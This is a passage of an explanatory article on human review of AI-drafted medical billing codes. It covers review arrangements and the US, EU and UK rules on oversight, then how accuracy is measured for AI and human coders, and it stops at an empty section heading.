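# Supervised automation of regulated office work: how people check AI output in medical coding and records processing

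## What supervised automation means in office work with records

In supervised automation, an AI system produces an office's routine output and people check all of it, selected items, or a sample. The output may be billing codes for a hospital stay, data taken from a form, or a recommendation to pay or refuse a claim. In regulated work, outside rules define a correct result, and the office is responsible for results that break them. In medical coding, for example, coders translate a patient's record into standard diagnosis and procedure codes, which hospitals need for billing and health agencies need for statistics. A single code can change a hospital's payment by thousands of dollars.

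### From the clinical note to the paid claim

In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman arrives at an American emergency department with fever and shortness of breath. A doctor orders a chest X-ray, a radiologist reads it, and the hospital admits her for four days with pneumonia. Doctors, nurses and the laboratory add notes and results to her record during the stay, and a doctor writes a discharge summary at the end. AKASA, which sells coding software to hospitals, puts a typical inpatient record at 60 documents and 50,000 words, according to TechTarget's trade-press report *AKASA launches AI for autonomous mid-cycle coding*.

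After a patient is discharged, a coder reads the record and gives each condition a code from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. For example, pneumonia with no identified organism is coded as J18.9. The edition in force since 1 October 2026 has 74,879 codes after 190 additions and 30 deletions, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*.

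Procedures are coded in other systems, depending on who is billing. Coders use ICD-10-PCS for hospital inpatient procedures. It has 79,256 codes for fiscal 2027, according to *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*, a notice from ACDIS, a professional association for documentation specialists. Doctors bill separately for their own work and use CPT (Current Procedural Terminology), a code set that the American Medical Association maintains. Hospitals also use CPT for outpatient services. The radiologist's reading of a two-view chest X-ray is CPT 71046. So this one visit produces at least two claims, one from the hospital and one from the physicians.

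Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, bases most of its payment for her stay on a diagnosis related group, or DRG, rather than paying item by item. Software assigns the group. *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025), an explainer from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, lists the inputs: one principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses, up to 25 procedures, and the patient's age, sex and discharge status. In fiscal 2026 there were 346 base groups. Medicare splits most of them into two or three severity levels, depending on whether the patient also had a complication or another illness and how serious it was, which makes 772 groups in all.

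Each group has a weight that reflects its expected cost. Before adjustments for local wages, teaching and other factors, the payment is this weight times the base rate, which in fiscal 2026 was $7,277 ($6,753 for operating costs plus $524 for capital). With invented weights of 0.7 for pneumonia without complications and 1.3 for pneumonia with a major complication, the hospital would receive about $5,090 for the first and $9,460 for the second. A single code on the claim, J96.01 for acute respiratory failure with low blood oxygen, can account for the whole difference. If the doctor documented that condition and the coder misses it, the hospital loses about $4,400. If the claim includes the code but the record does not support it, the hospital overcharges Medicare by the same amount. Billing for more serious conditions or costlier services than the record supports is called upcoding.

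The clinician makes the diagnosis and is legally accountable for it, and the coder works from the clinician's notes. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, and NCHS, the federal health statistics centre, describe good coding as a joint effort of clinician and coder. They also call for the coder to review the entire record. Where the notes are vague or contradictory, the coder sends the doctor a question and waits for an answer. *Automated Clinical Coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022), a review that predates current AI systems, lists the four steps in the British coding standard: analyse, locate, assign and verify. It reports that a coder in Scotland handles about 60 cases a day. For complex American inpatient cases, TechTarget cites a benchmark of four to six charts a day.

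When the coder has finished, the billing office sends the claim. The insurer runs its own checks, then pays, refuses or asks for the record, and it may reopen a paid claim later. Sending the claim is the most important of these steps. Before then, a wrong code only has to be corrected, but once the claim is sent, the error affects payment and enters the patient's billing history.

### Four ways to divide the work

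After a patient is discharged, an AI system can read the record and produce a set of codes for the claim. The codes are a draft until a person, called the reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects them. Offices differ in how much of this checking the reviewer actually does, and four arrangements cover most of what is on the market.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the person sees | When an error takes effect |
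|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among suggestions | The coder, code by code | The record, with suggested codes beside it | When the coder completes the claim |
| Full review | The reviewer, draft by draft | Every complete draft, with the record to hand | When the reviewer accepts a wrong draft |
| Exception review | The reviewer for selected drafts, a rule or score for the others | Selected drafts only | On acceptance for selected drafts, immediately for the others |
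| Release followed by sampling | The AI system, within limits that managers set | A random sample of finished records | Immediately, before anyone has looked |

Choosing among suggestions is the oldest of these. Hospitals have used "computer-assisted coding" since the early 2000s, according to TechTarget's *Amid staffing shortages, AI becomes medical coding's backup hire*. The coder still builds the claim and adds every code to it. This is a borderline case of supervised automation because the AI system contributes only pieces of the work.

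Full review can look almost the same on the screen as coding from a list of suggestions. But a coder with suggestions starts from the record and decides what to add, whereas a reviewer starts from a finished draft and decides what, if anything, to change before accepting it as the claim.

With exception review, reviewers may never see most drafts. The AI system attaches a confidence score to each draft, and the office picks a confidence threshold, the score above which a draft goes out without review. The office can also set simple rules, such as sending every stay above a certain value to a reviewer. Someone in management chooses the threshold, and the software applies that one decision to thousands of records. Reviewers cannot catch a mistake in a high-scoring draft, because that draft is not in their queue.

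Under release followed by sampling, the office sends out all output without holding any for review. Auditors later draw finished records at random and code them again independently. The office can use this sample to estimate how often the output is wrong, correct the claims in the sample, and look for patterns in the errors. Wrong claims outside the sample have already gone out, and they stay uncorrected unless a pattern leads the office back to them.

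Real offices mix these arrangements. A hospital might release its radiology claims unreviewed, sample them monthly, and keep full review for surgery. AI can also do part of the checking. In September, Pennic (2026) reported in *Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI for CDI and Coding* that the software company Abridge has a tool that audits inpatient claims before billing against what the patient and clinician said at the bedside. Adding a second AI system does not by itself change the arrangement, because it still matters whether a person looks at the claim before it is sent.

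### Where the idea comes from

Engineers worked on this division of labour long before office AI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They focused on supervisory control, where a computer carries out parts of the task and a person instructs it, watches it and steps in. They laid out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything (level 1) to a machine acting alone (level 10). In the condensed form that later writers use, the computer offers alternatives at level 2, recommends one at level 4, acts if the person approves at level 5, and acts and then informs the person at level 7.

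Three of the office arrangements fit this scale fairly well. Choosing among suggestions falls at levels 2 to 4, full review at level 5, and release followed by sampling at level 7 or above. Exception review has no single place on the scale because the confidence threshold determines whether each record is handled at level 5 or at level 7 or above.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A coding office can choose the level of automation for each one separately. It may let software gather the documents and pick out the relevant findings unsupervised, have a person confirm the codes, and then send the claim automatically.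 They also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which fits coding well. Dong and colleagues were already asking in 2022 whether coders would become editors of machine output.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter on research needs in human factors, described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A reviewer of AI drafts is usually busier, with a queue to clear. Reviewers also have more time to catch errors than someone operating a submarine's arm, who often can't wait. A claim can be held until the next day, so coding errors can nearly always be caught before they take effect, although the office may not want to pay for the checking.

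Supervision in this engineering tradition also includes planning, programming the machine, diagnosing its faults and learning from experience. In a coding office, several people are likely to share these duties. A manager chooses the services and the threshold, the vendor adjusts the model, and the reviewer only corrects drafts. "Human oversight" can refer to any of them.

### Who uses it now, and what vendors call it

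The most useful official account is *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, a short technology briefing that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, published in July 2026. GAO reports that tools that suggest codes for a coder to review are already widely used, while tools that assign codes autonomously are new. It found few independent studies of either kind's accuracy.

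GAO also cites a rise from 21% to 28% between 2024 and 2026 in the share of clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding. The figures come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) and are weaker evidence about coding than they seem. The 1,342 respondents to this question were physicians, and the item covered "documentation of billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes". A doctor who uses an AI scribe to write up visits but has never seen a billing tool counts towards the 28%. A hospital whose billing department codes with AI may not count if its doctors don't know about it, and 9% of respondents were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. The rise is probably real, but the figures don't measure the share of claims or hospitals with AI coding.

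UC Davis Health, an academic medical centre in California, has brought in autonomous coding for areas like radiology. Tami McMasters Gomez, who runs the department between clinical care and billing, told TechTarget that mammograms, MRIs and CT scans are high-volume and repetitive, and that coding them often takes 12 to 15 full-time staff, whom she struggles to hire. Two or three years earlier, she said, a system could need a year or more of training to reach a threshold of 60%, and staff still had to stop the other 40% of the work for exception review. A recent vendor reached the threshold in seven to ten business days.

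Gomez calls this coding autonomous but also insists on "a human in the loop", with quality checks and audits. Both descriptions can fit the same office because neither specifies which records a person sees or whether they see them before the claim goes out. She was not confident about inpatient stays, where one missed or wrong diagnosis could make a $40,000 difference.

On 2 October, AKASA (2026) announced what it calls the first autonomous AI platform for coding and documentation. The company says the product codes an inpatient case completely, with no human intervention, in as little as 90 seconds after discharge. It also reports an evaluation in which its AI matched or beat human coders on key accuracy measures "for the bulk of inpatient cases", in TechTarget's words. If the remaining cases go to human coders, the arrangement is exception review. The TechTarget article also places AKASA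 among vendors that keep human experts in the loop to catch errors. AKASA's customers account for about 10% of US inpatient discharges, but that figure covers its whole business rather than the new product.

Vendors have used the words just as loosely in other launches this year. In August, Oracle Health added "automated" coding of physicians' fees to its clinical software (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review*). The same month, Athelas released billing agents that complete tasks instead of recommending them. According to LA Times Studios' *Athelas Claims a First in Agentic Practice Management*, the product posts payments to accounts on its own but only drafts corrections for refused claims.

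Black Book Research, a market research firm that ranks medical coding vendors, writes in *Beyond Coding* (2026) that autonomous coding is "not a single operating model" and wants buyers to separate coding assistance from "touchless" assignment. However, its 2026 ranking still puts computer-assisted and autonomous coding in one category, with one winner.

### Other records work of the same shape

Medical coding is one of several jobs in which someone turns a long file into a short decision or code under written rules. Insurers run software over incoming claims and have staff review those it flags. In disability benefits, examiners search a claimant's medical file for evidence that meets the agency's criteria, and software can find the relevant pages or propose a finding. Lawyers in large lawsuits use programs to rank documents by likely relevance. They read the documents near the top and sample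 the rest to estimate what they missed, combining exception review with sampling. Statistical offices use software to code most causes of death on death certificates and pass the certificates it cannot resolve to trained coders. The consequences of an error vary a good deal across these jobs. A miscoded death slightly distorts a statistical table, a wrong disability finding can leave someone without an income for months, and a privileged letter disclosed to the other side in a lawsuit is hard to take back.

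## What the law requires of the person who checks

A hospital that bills Medicare and an insurer that refuses an operation may both employ people to check AI drafts, but different laws apply to them. Some laws penalise a wrong result, whoever or whatever produced it. Others reserve certain decisions for a person. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires that people be able to supervise the system effectively. American medical coding falls mostly under laws about wrong results, so a hospital can largely choose how to check its codes.

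### Liability for a wrong claim

The main American law is the False Claims Act, which covers money claimed from the federal government. The U.S. Code section *False claims* imposes liability on anyone who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented, a false or fraudulent claim". The Act also covers claims made to contractors who spend federal money, so it can apply to a bill sent to a private company that runs a Medicare plan, but not to one sent to a purely commercial insurer.

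For an office that uses AI, the important word in the Act is "knowingly". It covers actual knowledge that information is false, as well as deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government does not have to prove intent to defraud, but an honest mistake is not enough. If a coder misreads one note and the hospital bills for a condition the patient never had, the hospital owes the money back but has not broken the Act.

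The Act does not mention AI or require a person to review a claim before it goes out. A hospital can release AI codes without review and stay within the law if it has good reason to think the codes are right. Its legal position weakens as evidence of errors builds up. If auditors tell managers that the software keeps adding respiratory failure to pneumonia stays without support in the notes, and the managers leave it running, they come close to having actual knowledge that the next such claims are false. If managers never sample the output, the government can argue deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The Act does not define "reckless disregard", so it is hard to predict how little checking a court would tolerate. Under exception review, no reviewer sees the claims that pass the confidence threshold, so the knowledge that matters for those claims may be that of the manager who set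 it.

The statute sets a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000, adjusted for inflation, plus three times the government's loss. In the invented pneumonia case, where an unsupported code overcharged Medicare by about $4,400, that comes to about $13,200 plus a penalty of at least $5,000. Software can repeat the same error on hundreds of claims. A court may reduce the multiple to two if the provider reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any case has begun and without knowing of an investigation, and cooperates fully. Private individuals can also sue in the government's name, so a coder who sees colleagues approve drafts without reading them could start a case.

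A provider can also break the Act after it has been paid, by knowingly avoiding an obligation to pay the government. The Act's definition of "obligation" includes keeping an overpayment. A separate Medicare rule generally gives providers 60 days to report and return an overpayment once they have identified it. When an office releases everything and samples afterwards, its audits protect the hospital against a charge of wilful ignorance, but they also identify overpayments that the hospital must then repay.

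A National Law Review commentary on GAO's July briefing similarly concludes that providers remain responsible for their claims no matter how they generate the codes, and that liability under the Act depends on what they knew and on the circumstances.

The Act also applies only to overcharging, so omitting a code does not usually violate it. An office that designed its checks around this law alone would look for unsupported codes and neglect missing ones.

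### Decisions that a person must make

Insurers often refuse to pay for treatment because they judge that it is not medically necessary. In 2024, California restricted the use of AI in these refusals. According to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. This person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

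SB 1120 adds rules for AI software to an older requirement for a licensed professional. The tool may not base its determination solely on group data, the insurer must review the tool's performance periodically, and state regulators can inspect the tool. When the insurer refuses a request, its letter to the treating doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The law sets no minimum time for reading the file, but insurers must decide ordinary requests made before or during treatment within five business days, or within 72 hours when the patient's health is in serious danger.

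The law restricts approvals less than denials. The explicit ban on AI decisions covers denials, delays and modifications, and the older text lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve a request. Another sentence reserves determinations of medical necessity for licensed professionals. It could be read to include approvals, although it refers back to a paragraph about denials and modifications.

Arizona's law is much shorter. Arizona State Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) took effect after 30 June 2026. Before an insurer refuses a claim or a request for prior authorisation as medically unnecessary, its medical director must individually review the denial. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

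The enacted text never mentions AI. An earlier House version would have banned insurers from using it to deny claims on medical grounds, but legislators dropped that wording. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) still describes the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. That is a fair description of its effect, since a doctor has to act before any denial. But an insurer may still have AI read the file, propose the refusal and draft the letter. The word "solely" also lets a medical director rely heavily on the AI recommendation, as long as some independent judgment goes into the decision. A regulator would have trouble telling that apart from the quick signatures patients accused Cigna's doctors of giving.

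Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An office might try to avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes European regulators who anticipated this. Their joint guidance requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the British regulator adds that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has "rubber-stamped". In the regulators' reading, human involvement does not include nominal review, which is recorded approval by someone without the time, information or authority to judge the case.

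It is less clear how anyone would prove that a review was nominal. Green reports that the guidance treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a warning sign. On its own this is a poor test, because if 2% of an AI system's drafts are wrong, a reviewer who corrects every error and adds none will still accept 98% of them. A regulator would need to know how often the reviewer accepts drafts that are wrong.

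In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to a step before the final decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it supplied only a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose AI recommends refusing insurance claims. If the insurer's staff nearly always follow the recommendation, the company may be making the decision, even if the insurer signs the letter.

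The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The Act relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions in general but kept stricter ones for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data.

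These laws do not cover most medical coding. The California and Arizona laws apply to insurers' refusals of care. Article 22 and its British successor could in principle apply to any office, but a billing code mainly determines what a hospital is paid and, unlike a decision to stop a disability benefit, seldom has a legal effect on the patient by itself.

### Oversight that has to be effective

The EU's AI Act regulates the quality of supervision directly, though only for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret, override or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A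 typical case is a coder who accepts a wrong draft but would have coded the record correctly alone. Because this clause requires only awareness, a developer might argue that a warning on the screen and an hour of training are enough, whether or not reviewers then catch more errors.

Article 26 requires the office that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The office must also monitor how the system performs, keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but the article does not mention this.

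The Act does not generally require a person to approve every output. Article 14 makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must usually verify a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. An office could in principle use exception review for a high-risk system if it showed that the whole arrangement kept the risks down.

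Neither article applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Omnibus also softened a duty that covers all AI systems. Offices previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

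### Whether billing codes count as high-risk

A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, unless an exemption applies. The list does not include hospital billing, and the entries closest to records work cover assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, including healthcare, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

The European Commission has published worked examples that show roughly which systems count as high-risk. A system that recommends whether someone should receive unemployment benefit is high-risk, even though a case handler makes the decision. A system that flags benefit applications for a fraud check is also high-risk, because the flag can delay or block a payment. Software that an insurer uses to set health premiums is high-risk, but software that decides whether a health insurance claim is valid, or how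 much to pay, falls outside the insurance entry, because the insurer has already assessed the risk and set the price. Systems that assess companies' claims for reimbursement fall outside the benefits entry, because the claimant is not a natural person.

The examples do not mention billing codes, but the one closest to a hospital's claim is a company's claim for reimbursement. The AI system that prepares a hospital's claim also does not decide whether a patient may have treatment, so most coding software is probably not high-risk. A similar system could be high-risk if a public authority used it to decide what care a person may receive.

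In another of the Commission's examples, software summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. The benefits entry covers this use, but the Commission exempts it as a narrow procedural task because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If case handlers in practice read only the summary, that reason no longer applies. Adding a reviewer does not exempt a system that recommends an outcome, because human involvement by itself does not take a listed use out of the high-risk class, according to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

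These classifications may still change. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

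If this reading is right, the law with the most detailed requirements for reviewers will apply to benefits offices but not to most billing codes.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that a person can tell when the algorithm is wrong. Green reviews the research and concludes that people mostly cannot. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and trust an algorithm more when it comes with an explanation, even if the recommendation is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

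Green also concludes that if human oversight does not work, a rule requiring it makes a flawed system look safe and helps an agency adopt it. His main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that is not allowed to change any is pointless.

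Oversight rules can also shift blame to lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to use it. California's requirement to name the professional behind each refusal carries a similar risk. It gives the treating doctor someone to call, but it can also lead people to blame the reviewer for a wrong refusal when the real cause may be a long queue. SB 1120 partly guards against this by placing duties on the insurer as well.

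The best reply to Green is that the difficulty of checking depends on the task. Much of his evidence comes from judges, police officers and experimental volunteers who assessed predictions, often about whether someone would commit a crime, and could not look up the answer. A coding reviewer can open the record and see whether a doctor documented respiratory failure. Green argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one, but checking a single code against the note it is based on is probably easier than coding the stay from scratch. The advantage shrinks when the AI has missed a code, because the reviewer then has to search the rest of the record.

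Green accepts that oversight can improve and says how much is an open empirical question. One method he finds promising is having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Supporters of oversight rules can build on this, because oversight can be useful without being perfect. An office can measure how many wrong drafts its reviewers catch and decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable. Regulators could read "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring that kind of evidence, but they have no agreed standard for it yet. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is effective, or when a reviewer understands a system well enough, and why compliance tests are likely to be complex.

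Anyone who defends Article 14 by pointing to measured results has already accepted Green's demand for evidence. He proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before they use it. His objection remains strong against any rule that a signature can satisfy, but it is weaker against the False Claims Act, because a reviewer's approval does not make an unsupported code correct, and the hospital still owes the money. Even under that Act, a hospital could cite thousands of recorded approvals to argue that it was not reckless, and a court would have to ask whether anyone had read the drafts.

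### What a reviewer needs under each rule

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. The table lists what each one requires and includes regulators' guidance for Article 22.

| Rule | Time | Information | Authority | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | None set | None set, but ignoring signs of error can be reckless | None set | None set, but evidence of checking bears on what the provider knew |
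| California SB 1120 | No minimum; usually at most five business days, or 72 hours if urgent | Provider's recommendation, medical history, individual circumstances | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Written reasons, with the responsible professional's name and direct number |
| Arizona HB 2175 | None set, but review must precede denial | Enough for independent medical judgment | Medical director | None set |
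| GDPR Article 22 | None set | All information relevant to the decision | Competence and power to change the outcome | None in the article itself |
| UK Act of 2025 | None set | Enough for "meaningful" involvement | Enough for "meaningful" involvement | None in the test itself |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | None set, though "support" may include it | The system's capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Power to disregard, override or stop the system | Automatic logs, for at least six months |

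## Measuring how often people and AI get the codes wrong

An office has to measure how often AI drafts are wrong before it decides how to check them. Otherwise it can't tell whether its reviewers are effective, because it doesn't know how many errors there were to catch. A hospital's legal position under the False Claims Act also depends partly on what it knew about its errors. Published accuracy figures for AI coding range from about 5% to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

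### What counts as an error

Suppose the invented pneumonia patient should have six codes, and the AI drafts five.

| In the record | Correct code | AI draft | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, organism not identified | J18.9 | J18.9 | None |
| Acute respiratory failure with low blood oxygen | J96.01 | Nothing | Missing code |
| Type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar | E11.65 | E11.9 (diabetes without complications) | Wrong detail |
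| High blood pressure | I10 | I10 | None |
| Raised blood fats | E78.5 | E78.5 | None |
| Former smoker | Z87.891 | Nothing | Missing code |
| Acute kidney failure, suspected on the first day and then ruled out | None | N17.9 | Unsupported code |

Three of the five drafted codes are correct. Precision is the share of drafted codes that are correct, here 3/5 or 60%. Recall is the share of the correct codes that appear in the draft, here 3/6 or 50%. Researchers usually combine the two in a single number between 0 and 1, called F1:

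F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A draft with only the pneumonia code would have perfect precision, but its recall would be 1/6 and its F1 would be 0.29. To score many records, researchers can pool all the codes before calculating F1 (micro-F1), so common codes dominate the result. They can also calculate F1 for each code and average the scores (macro-F1), so a rare code counts as much as a common one.

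Ordinary accuracy, the share of all yes-or-no decisions that are right, is useless here because a draft that listed no codes for this patient would still be right about all but six of the roughly 75,000 codes in ICD-10-CM, an accuracy of 99.99%.

F1 also doesn't reflect how much each error matters. Leaving out the smoking history lowers it as much as leaving out the respiratory failure, which affects the payment far more. The wrong diabetes code counts twice, as an unsupported code and as a missing one, although the coder only has to fix one line. Missing and unsupported codes count equally in F1, but the False Claims Act mainly covers unsupported ones.

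An office could instead score whether the draft reaches the right payment group, but wrong codes can lead to the right group by chance. If the AI missed the respiratory failure and added another major complication that the patient never had, the payment could be correct but the patient's history would be wrong.

### What "95% accuracy" can mean

A vendor that claims 95% accuracy might mean that 95% of its drafted codes are correct, that its drafts contain 95% of the codes they should, or that 95% of records need no change. Suppose each record has 12 codes and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a whole record is right is 0.95 to the 12th power, or 54%, so nearly half of the records need a correction even though 95% of the codes are right.

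Errors are probably not independent, because they tend to cluster in long or badly documented records. This leaves more of the other records fully correct. With the same 95% accuracy per code, the share of fully correct records could range from 40%, if every wrong code fell in a different record, to 95%, if the errors filled some records completely and left the rest error-free.

The number of codes per record also greatly affects how many records are coded entirely correctly. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) used data in which outpatient notes had an average of 2.3 codes and hospital stays had 14.5. If each code had a 95% chance of being correct and errors were independent, about 90% of two-code records would be entirely correct, compared with only 49% of 14-code records.

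Researchers can also raise a score by asking for less detail. If they compared only the first three characters of each code, the diabetes code in the invented draft would count as correct, and the draft's F1 would rise from 0.55 to 0.73. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that one model, tested on synthetic records, had an F1 of 0.864 for the broad category, 0.704 for the exact code, and 0.629 when it also had to locate the supporting evidence in the note. A reviewer needs that evidence to check a code quickly, so the last figure may be the most useful for supervised automation.

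Another way to raise scores is to shorten the list of possible answers. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) reports lower scores when a model chooses from all of the roughly 70,000 codes than when it chooses only from codes that occur in the test. Scores are most flattering when the list is very short. HCC Buddy (2026), a website for medical coders, describes a June preprint that reports 91.45% "medical accuracy". The researchers took the ten most frequent principal diagnoses among 13,645 hospital admissions and merged them into seven categories. Sorting patients into these categories is a reasonable research task, but the result can't be used for billing.

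### Scoring whole records

*Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (Lu, Liou and colleagues, 2025) reports two evaluations of the same system at a medical centre in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. In development, the system had an F1 of 0.66, with a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.55. A professional coder then compared its output with human coding for 2,632 hospital stays between February and April 2023. The system got every code right in only 17% of the stays, with a monthly range of 10.6% to 19.8%. In 28% of the stays, it did not produce the principal diagnosis.

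This system predates current language models, so its scores are out of date, but the gap between the two ways of scoring is still relevant. The team also compared the broad diagnostic category of each stay, the first step towards a payment group. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Overall kappa was 0.592, which is moderate. It was 0.845 for respiratory diseases and 0.505 for hormonal and metabolic ones, so a hospital that looked only at the overall figure would miss a large difference between its departments.

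Newer systems also get whole records right much less often when the records need more codes. HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* (2026) summarises a July study of 120 plastic surgery reports. A draft counted as correct only if it had every CPT code and no extra ones.

| Who or what coded the reports | 1–2 codes | 3 codes | 4 or more codes | All reports |
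|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.0 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 21.7% |
| Outside professional auditors | 65.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| ProCode, a specialised tool | 100.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |

Six of the ProCode study's eight authors work for or with the company that makes the tool, the test reports came from the company's own data, and the study's own panel of two surgeons and two billing specialists set the correct answers. The tool may be as accurate as reported, but nobody outside the company has reproduced the result. The scoring also left out modifiers, the suffixes that give details such as which side of the body a surgeon operated on. HCC Buddy considers modifiers the part of surgical coding most likely to lead to a refused claim.

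The study defends scoring by record on the grounds that an insurer may refuse a claim with one code too many or too few. HCC Buddy objects that employers judge working coders code by code, and that the auditors in the study could not ask the surgeon questions, as they normally would. Both points are fair, but they concern different uses of the score. An office that wants to know how many drafts it can release unchanged needs the share of fully correct records. It should count by code if it wants to compare two coders or find out which codes cause trouble. If a vendor gives only one of these figures, the office has to guess the other.

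### How accurate human coders are

AI is usually compared with human coders, who make a lot of mistakes themselves. A review cited by Dong and colleagues reported that coding accuracy in British studies averaged about 83%, ranging from 50% to 98% across studies. A range that wide suggests that the studies differed in what they counted, as well as in how good the coders were.

In Scotland's 2019–20 assessment, coders got the patient's main condition right 92.5% of the time for three-digit codes and 88.8% for four-digit codes. These percentages exclude secondary conditions, which coders can more easily overlook. Dong and colleagues report under-coding for around 20% of common conditions in Scotland, so the percentages probably overstate the accuracy of the record as a whole.

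Doctors who code make similar mistakes. In a German study of 100 PET/CT reports, an experienced nuclear medicine physician coding by hand made 18 errors, according to Ridley, in *ChatGPT is fast, accurate for ICD-10 coding of PET/CT exams*. Most of the errors concerned detail, with 17 in the fourth and fifth characters and 3 in the first, according to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT handy for ICD-10 coding of PET/CT reports*. A colleague who coded with ChatGPT's help made 6 errors in total. Administrators may do worse. *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Procedure Extraction in Orthopedic Surgery* compared 14 models with an administrator's labels for 800 real operative notes. The models did better by up to 10 points of macro-F1, though the task included only 74 kinds of procedure.

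An AI system that is wrong on 10% of records might therefore be more accurate than the people it replaces. Its mistakes may still be harder to manage, because it repeats them from record to record, while different coders at a hospital miss different things.

### When two good coders disagree

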